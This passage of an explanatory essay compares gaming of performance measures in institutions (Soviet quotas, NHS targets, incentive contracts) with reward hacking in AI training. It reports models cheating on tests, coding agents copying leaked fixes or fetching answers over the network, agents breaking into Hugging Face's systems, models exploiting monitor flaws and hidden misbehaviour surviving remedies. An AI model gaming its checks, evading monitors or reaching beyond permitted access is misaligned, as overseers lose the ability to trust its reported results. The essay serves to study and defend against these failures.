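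Simplicity doesn't solve the problem either. The Soviet count of nails was about as simple as a measure can be, yet it did harm. The body count in Vietnam also did harm, though it was meant to be hard to inflate, since a measure that is hard to falsify can still leave out most of what matters.

Some of the disagreement comes from using measures for different purposes. Reinforcement learning needs a single number, so a developer can't train on Thomas's separate metrics without combining them, but people deciding whether to release a model can look at all of them. A developer could follow both pieces of advice by training on a few measures that are hard to fake and judging the result by many others.

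Acemoglu's case for narrower models has some support. In Anthropic's experiments, a model that learned to cheat on programming tests began to misbehave in unrelated ways, which is the kind of distortion he suspects. But OpenAI's boat-racing program could play only one game and still hacked its reward. Making a model narrower does more to limit how far the damage spreads than to prevent reward hacking.

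Holmstrom and Milgrom would also draw the boundaries differently. In their model, an employer should give the tasks that are easy to measure to one worker, with strong incentives, and the rest to another. Legal work mixes both kinds, since a program can check whether a cited case exists, but it is much harder to measure whether the advice was wise. An AI model confined to law could still learn to cite real cases while neglecting the quality of its advice.

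### Models that find loopholes in regulations

Other researchers have used reward hacking to study society's rules. *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society* describes 72 simulated rule systems, 32 of them based on real regulations that were later amended to close loopholes. The researchers removed those amendments and trained a language model to propose plans that would score well under the old rules. A second model worked out the consequences of each plan. Whenever a plan exploited a loophole, the researchers added a rule against it and continued training.

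The model's plans matched 61% of the real amendments, although nobody had told it to look for loopholes. One environment rewarded a traveller for reaching a destination cheaply. The model suggested booking a longer journey and leaving at the stopover, taking only hand luggage, and not using frequent-flyer accounts for such bookings. This plan matched nine of the ten changes that closed loopholes in airline tickets.

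Training added less than these results suggest. The same model without training found 54% when the researchers generated as many plans at once. On 20 rule systems set in fictional worlds, the untrained model did better than the trained one, finding 61% against 52%. The model evidently had much of the ability to find loopholes before this training, and for real regulations, some of that ability may have come from reading about the loopholes.

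The airline case also differs from ordinary reward hacking. The traveller gets the cheap journey they wanted, so the flaw is in the airline's rules rather than in the reward. Eurisko's winning fleets in the war game were a similar case. An AI system may do exactly what its user wants and still do harm by exploiting other people's rules.

Safeguards helped little. Models often refused when the researchers asked them directly for loopholes, but almost never refused when asked to earn a high score. When the trained model reviewed its own plans, it recognised only 37% of the loopholes as exploits. Making penalties up to 20 times larger delayed the first successful exploit but hardly changed how many the model found.

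The researchers suggest that governments could use such training to test a regulation before it takes effect, with experts checking each supposed loophole. Closing the loopholes would be harder than finding them. In five of the simulations, they continued for 100 rounds while adding new rules, and the model kept finding exploits. Its later plans often reworded an old trick to comply with the latest rule.

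## How can a measure be protected from those it judges?

Several arrangements make a measure harder or less rewarding to game, but none is known to make it completely safe from the people or software it judges. In 1976 Campbell recommended bringing in outside evaluators and watchdogs, studying more closely the indicators that seem to resist distortion, using several imperfect indicators instead of one, and evaluating programmes rather than people. Each of these recommendations has a rough counterpart in machine learning. AI developers also have some remedies that employers lack, because they can copy a model, run it again and retrain it.

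### Outside checks

An outside evaluator exposed the contractors' cheating in Texarkana. In a later American trial that paid contractors by results, the Seattle teachers' union acted as the watchdog. Campbell wanted to make such checks a permanent part of any system that relies on indicators.

England's National Health Service (NHS) shows what can happen when checks are patchy. From 2001 the government gave each NHS trust, the local body that runs hospitals or ambulances, a public star rating based on about 50 targets. Managers of trusts that did badly risked losing their jobs. *What's Measured Is What Matters* (Bevan and Hood, 2006) describes large improvements in the reported figures. By March 2003, almost nobody on an English waiting list had waited more than a year for hospital admission, compared with 10% in Scotland, 16% in Wales and 22% in Northern Ireland, none of which used star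 ratings. The LSE, Bevan's university, quotes the writer Nicholas Timmins, who had "no doubt" that the approach worked.

But nobody systematically audited the figures, and the trusts supplied many of them. In 2004–05, official figures showed 96% of emergency patients leaving the department within the four-hour target, but only 77% of patients surveyed said they had. The official figure had risen by about 19 percentage points since 2002 and the survey figure by 8, so waits probably got shorter, but by less than the government reported. Auditors spot-checked 41 trusts and found reporting errors at 19 and deliberate misreporting at three. A separate inspection found that a third of ambulance trusts had "corrected" response times to bring them under the eight-minute target.

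Checking the figures would not have caught harm outside the target, because the figures could have been accurate. One hospital met its waiting-time target for new eye patients by cancelling and delaying follow-up appointments, which the target didn't cover, and at least 25 patients lost their sight over two years. Staff revealed the harm by reporting clinical incidents. Bevan and Hood therefore recommend visits as well as data audits. They cite research on nursing homes in the United States and Australia, where inspectors almost always get a useful tip-off from staff during a visit.

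An outside check also fails if the checkers want the same numbers as the people they check. The officials who supervised Soviet factories had the same interest in the indicators as the managers, so they overlooked gaming and sometimes encouraged it.

AI developers can audit samples of a model's work. *MiMo-V2.6* (2026), a report on a language model, describes coding agents that were supposed to repair a bug but found the published fix and based their repair on it. The code passed its tests, so the shortcut was visible only in the record of the agents' actions. The developers turned such cases into training examples, screened the training tasks for exploits and kept auditing throughout training.

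A small audit can miss rare cheating. Someone who reads 100 answers has a 63% chance of seeing a trick that appears in 1% of all answers, but only a 10% chance if it appears in 0.1%. Since training makes a successful trick more common, repeated audits are more useful than a single early one.

Developers can also plant tasks that an honest model will fail. ImpossibleBench changes the tests for ordinary programming problems to contradict the instructions, so a model can pass only by cheating. EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* proposes testing whether easily hacked "canary" problems can give early warning that a model is learning to cheat.

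An automatic monitor can check every answer, but developers must decide what to do with its verdicts. In *Steering RL Training*, penalising flagged answers reduced reward hacking more than screening them out did. With less accurate monitors, though, penalties did more damage to the model's coding. Some models also learned to exploit flaws in the monitor. Using a monitor's verdict on a model's reasoning as a training target can likewise make that verdict unreliable.

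### Who supplies the data?

Campbell suggested studying the census and the cost-of-living index because both seemed relatively immune to distortion, but he didn't explain what protected them. The census is weak evidence, since he thought people trusted it in Chicago partly because so little depended on it. The cost-of-living index is a better example because the government used it to make decisions. A likely reason for its apparent immunity is that officials collect the prices from many shops, and no single shop gains much by misreporting them. NHS trusts, by contrast, reported many of the numbers that determined their own ratings.

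A coding agent that can read or change the tests used to judge its work is in a similar position to an NHS trust. The obvious remedy is to put the tests and answers out of its reach, but this is difficult. *MiMo-V2.6* reports that agents recovered leaked solutions from files in their working environment or retrieved them over the network. A developer has to close every such route, because an agent needs only one. A route that looks closed may not stay closed, as OpenAI found when its agents broke into Hugging Face's systems in search of test answers.

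### Several imperfect indicators

Campbell expected that using several indicators, all recognised as imperfect, would reduce the problem, though he noted that Ridgway doubted it. In his 1956 paper, as summarised by the accounting professor James Martin, Ridgway pointed out that someone judged by several measures has to decide whether a gain on one is worth a loss on another. This gets harder as measures are added. If ten measures are unrelated and a change is equally likely to improve or worsen each, only about one change in a thousand will improve all ten.

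An employer can avoid leaving staff to decide how to trade one measure against another by giving each measure a weight and adding them up. But Ridgway described an Air Force unit where a combined score led to lower morale, hostility between crews and distorted communication. Staff can also work out from the weights exactly how much of one thing they can sacrifice for another.

Manheim is more hopeful in *Building Less Flawed Metrics*, because even a crude measure of something neglected can reduce the pressure to drop it. A school judged only on reading and arithmetic has a reason to cut art, and counting the hours of art lessons would weaken that reason. However, extra measures help little if the same trick works on all of them, as when a school tests more subjects but pupils can cheat on every test.

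In machine learning, developers can combine several graders or use a rubric, a list of separate qualities to score. What these checks measure matters more than how many there are. *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trained models to answer questions about charts. When the reward depended only on the answer's format, it rose to 4.7 times its starting level, while accuracy rose to only 1.1 times its starting level. Each unit of extra reward brought 0.17 units of accuracy, compared with 0.72 to 0.77 when the reward also depended on the answer itself. More formatting checks would not have closed that gap. Ensembles of reward models have the same weakness when every model in them rewards padding.

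### Criteria that nobody can predict

The philosopher Jeremy Bentham argued in 1830 that candidates for the civil service would study the whole syllabus if they couldn't know which parts the examiners would test. Bevan and Hood apply the same idea to hospitals. They would publish in advance how the criteria will be chosen, but reveal the exact criteria only afterwards. They compare this to speed cameras, where drivers may know the locations but not which cameras are switched on.

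Ederer, Holden and Meyer (2018), in *Gaming and strategic opacity in incentive provision*, worked out when it is worth keeping workers uncertain about how their work will be rewarded. Suppose a worker has ten hours to divide between two tasks and finds one slightly easier, but the employer doesn't know which. If both pay £10 an hour, the worker does only the easier one. Now suppose a coin toss after the work is finished decides which task pays £20 an hour and which pays nothing. Ten hours on one task will earn either £200 or nothing, while five hours on each will earn £100 for certain. A worker who strongly dislikes risk will divide the time almost evenly.

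The employer has to pay higher wages for this balance, because people want more money to accept risk. Ederer and colleagues show that for any random scheme of this kind, some transparent contract gets the same total effort with less risk. Randomness is therefore worthwhile only if the employer badly needs both tasks done. It fails if the worker doesn't mind risk much, and it is unnecessary if the employer already knows which task the worker prefers.

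This weakens the case for protecting a reward by randomly changing the weights of its graders. Reinforcement learning usually maximises average reward, so it behaves like a worker who is indifferent to risk. In the example, both ways of dividing the time earn £100 on average, so such a worker would still do only the easier task.

Hidden test cases work differently, by measuring something the visible tests leave out. In *Inoculation Prompting*, Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) gave models programming problems with one visible test and judged the code on that test and two hidden ones. If the visible test checks that 2 and 3 add up to 5, a program that always returns 5 will pass it but fail a hidden test that uses numbers with a different sum. Hidden tests work even without an aversion to risk, because the shortcut no longer earns the reward.

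Secrecy becomes less effective over time, though, because people can work out hidden criteria from who gets rewarded, as Manheim notes. This is one reason examiners write new questions every year. Even then, test-takers benefit from knowing what types of question usually come up, and AI benchmarks re-created in an old test's style share this weakness. A model in training receives a score for each of thousands of attempts, so it can learn to exploit an unchanging hidden test without ever seeing it. Hiding the tests also helps little when the answer is public, as it was for the bugs in *MiMo-V2.6*.

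Secrecy can matter even more when the person being monitored is trying not to be caught. Harold Shipman, an English family doctor, murdered at least 215 patients between 1975 and 1998. An official inquiry recommended a statistical method of monitoring deaths. When applied to old records, the method would have identified him in 1988. Bevan and Hood think that if he had known the method's threshold, he would probably have stayed below it.

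### Lowering the stakes

Campbell also wanted to give people less reason to interfere with a measure. He urged evaluation researchers to compare policies and to refuse to judge individual administrators, pupils or welfare recipients. He thought this was morally right, but admitted his position was partly cowardice, because people whose careers are at stake can sabotage an evaluation. He also advised politicians to justify a new programme by the seriousness of the problem, so that they could try something else if the programme failed. Critics replied that leaders who sound unsure of a programme will get only half-hearted work from the people who run it.

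Economists reached a similar conclusion from the multitask model, in which weak incentives are best when much of the job is hard to measure. Some firms also withhold part of the reward until they have seen how employees achieved their results. *Performance Measure Properties* (2006), a study of managers at car dealerships, found that the dealerships gave most weight to the measures hardest to distort or manipulate. They used promotions and greater autonomy, which they could award after the fact, to deter manipulation of the bonus measures. But Manheim points out that such discretion can seem unfair and can itself become corrupt.

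A milder approach is to reward people for reaching a standard but not for exceeding it. A salesperson with a fixed target has less reason to harass customers than one who earns more for every sale. But people may then do no more than the standard requires. Soviet managers avoided beating their targets by much, because planners would then raise the next year's targets. A limit can also become a target. Manheim repeats an observation by Steven Shorrock, a human factors specialist, that airlines try to schedule crews as close as possible to the maximum duty hours allowed.

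In machine learning, the nearest equivalent to a weak incentive is *early stopping*. Developers keep a separate measure out of training, check the model against it at intervals, and stop when its score on that measure begins to fall, even if the reward is still rising. In the experiments by Gao and colleagues, where true quality rose and then fell, this could have kept most of the gain. Just as a weak incentive works because employees have other reasons to do their jobs well, early stopping relies on good behavior the model already had before this stage of training.

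Protecting a measure depends on having a separate one that doesn't share the reward's faults. The developer also has to be careful about how often to use this second measure. Someone who scores 30 equally good versions of a model on it and keeps the one with the highest score will overestimate that version by about two standard errors, because of the optimizer's curse.

### Taking the remedies back to institutions

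In 2022 the machine learning researcher Jascha Sohl-Dickstein suggested that institutions could borrow remedies for *overfitting*. A model overfits when further training improves its results on the training examples but makes it worse on new ones. Sohl-Dickstein regards this as a strong form of Goodhart's law, in which the thing people care about gets worse instead of just no longer improving.

Several of the proposals add noise, as developers do when they randomly disturb a model's inputs. Teachers could set tests on unannounced dates, which is close to Bentham's idea. A popular school could fill its places by a lottery that favours stronger candidates, so applicants gain less from polishing every detail. The equivalent of early stopping might be a short deadline for grant applications, which limits the effort put into them. Other proposals copy the penalties that keep a model's parameters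 small. For example, a court fee could rise with the square of the number of lawsuits an organisation files.

Sohl-Dickstein offers these as ideas to explore and has not tested them. The court fee shows a limit of the comparison with overfitting, because litigants can split themselves up to avoid a penalty, which a model's parameters can't do. If the fee in units is the square of the number of lawsuits, an organisation that files 100 pays 10,000 units. If it splits into ten organisations that file ten each, they pay 1,000 in total. Sohl-Dickstein also warns against making institutions more capable, a remedy that works surprisingly well in machine learning, because an institution with the wrong goals would pursue them more effectively.

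### Giving a model permission to cheat

A developer can use *inoculation prompting* when training examples show the model cheating and the cheating can't easily be removed. The developer adds an instruction to each example that asks for the cheating, trains the model on the altered examples, and leaves the instruction out when people use the model. This method has no close precedent among human institutions. An employer can't do the same, because it would mean changing the orders employees remember acting under.

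Wichers and colleagues only sketch a mathematical explanation, but a simple choice between two answers illustrates it. Training pushes a model to make the example answers more likely. Suppose the example answer is a cheating one, which the model would give 1% of the time when asked for a solution and 80% of the time when asked to cheat. The push is proportional to the gap between that probability and 1, which is 0.99 in the first case and 0.20 in the second. The instruction to cheat already accounts for most of the cheating, so the model has less to learn as a general habit.

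Researchers fine-tuned a small language model, Qwen 2 7B, on programming answers that all cheated by hard-coding the result of the visible test. All four inoculation prompts they tried worked better than training normally and then asking for a general solution when using the model. With two of them, the model wrote correct programs more often than it had before training, presumably because it had still learned to follow instructions and write valid code. Instructions unrelated to cheating worked much less well.

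They also tested whether the best instructions were the ones that most strongly brought out the bad behaviour before training. A correlation of 1 in the table would mean that how strongly an instruction did this perfectly predicted its success.

| What the examples taught | Model | Instruction added in training | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard-coding answers to pass a test | Mixtral | Write code that works only on that test | 0.57 |
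| Agreeing with the user's sums | Gemma 2B | The user's answer is correct | 0.57 |
| Rating reviews higher if they mention ambiance | Llama 3 8B | Give such reviews higher ratings | 0.90 |
| Insulting people on Reddit | Qwen 2 7B | Write a mean reply | 0.69 |

These results broadly support the explanation, but the programming experiment with Qwen doesn't fit it neatly. None of the instructions made that model cheat before training, yet they still worked. The method is also sensitive to wording. In the experiment on agreeing with the user's sums, an instruction to "behave" as if the user's answer was right became much less effective when "behave" was replaced with "respond". *Inoculation Adapters* (2026) found that such prompts often fail to bring out the unwanted behaviour, perhaps because models refuse harmful requests, and proposes using trained add-ons instead.

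Inoculation doesn't erase what the model has learned. *Inoculation Prompting* (2025), a separate paper with the same main title, studied models trained on insecure code with an instruction to be malicious. The models behaved normally by default but misbehaved when told "You are evil" and, to some extent, even when told "You write secure code". *Conditional misalignment* (2026) warns that common remedies can hide bad behaviour until something in the context triggers it. An audit that uses only ordinary prompts could therefore pass a model that is still unsafe.

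The evidence from reinforcement learning is mixed. In Anthropic's experiments, telling a model that cheating was acceptable did not stop it from cheating, but largely prevented the wider misbehaviour. *Steering RL Training* found that inoculation gave modest protection against learning to cheat, but it reduced performance somewhat and the results varied widely between runs. *Recontextualization Mitigates Specification Gaming Without Modifying the Specification* describes a variant that avoids asking for bad answers. The model answers under an instruction to behave well, and the developer then trains it on those answers paired with an instruction that permits misbehaviour.

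The permission seems to work better in the prompt than as background knowledge. *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) first trained a model on about 56,000 invented documents that presented reward hacking as compatible with good behaviour. This training did not prevent wider misbehaviour once the model learned to hack, even though invented documents had changed o3's behaviour in the experiments on its beliefs about its grader.

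### Teaching a model to admit failure

If a checker gives 1 for passing and 0 for failing, a model that honestly reports it couldn't do the task gets 0, while one that cheats successfully gets 1. Bevan and Hood describe the same pressure on hospitals. St George's, a London hospital trust, twice reported its own poor results in heart and lung transplants and chose to suspend the programme. Bevan and Hood call such organisations "saints", and fear that under targets they will learn that honest reporting counts against them.

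Developers can try training models on examples of honest failure. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Realistic Scenarios Through Representation Engineering* (2026) includes "Honest failure over dishonest success" among its written principles for models. If the tests contradict the specification, the model should follow the specification and report the conflict. In December 2025, OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* presented an early method for training models to report when they have broken instructions or taken a shortcut.

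The evidence that bad examples do harm is stronger than the evidence that good ones help. *Countdown-Code* (2026) used a number puzzle in which researchers can check both whether a program passes its test and whether its arithmetic is right. Models learned to cheat from fine-tuning examples that contained only trace amounts of cheating. Reinforcement learning then strengthened the habit, and it spread to other programming tests. Removing such examples is therefore worthwhile even if they are rare.

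*Reporting Tasks as Reward-Hackable* proposes rewarding a model for reporting that a task can be gamed. The idea was untested when the post appeared, and the reward would create a new measure to game. If every report earned half as much as a solution, a model with less than a 50% chance of solving a task would earn more on average by reporting it, even if the task had no flaw. Developers would have to check the reports, perhaps starting with tasks like those in ImpossibleBench, where they know which tests are wrong.

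Good habits may also fail to survive later training. *It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026) gave versions of OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-20b "character training", meant to instil rules or values, and then trained them by reinforcement learning on programming tasks that they could hack. The character training did not stop them from learning to cheat.
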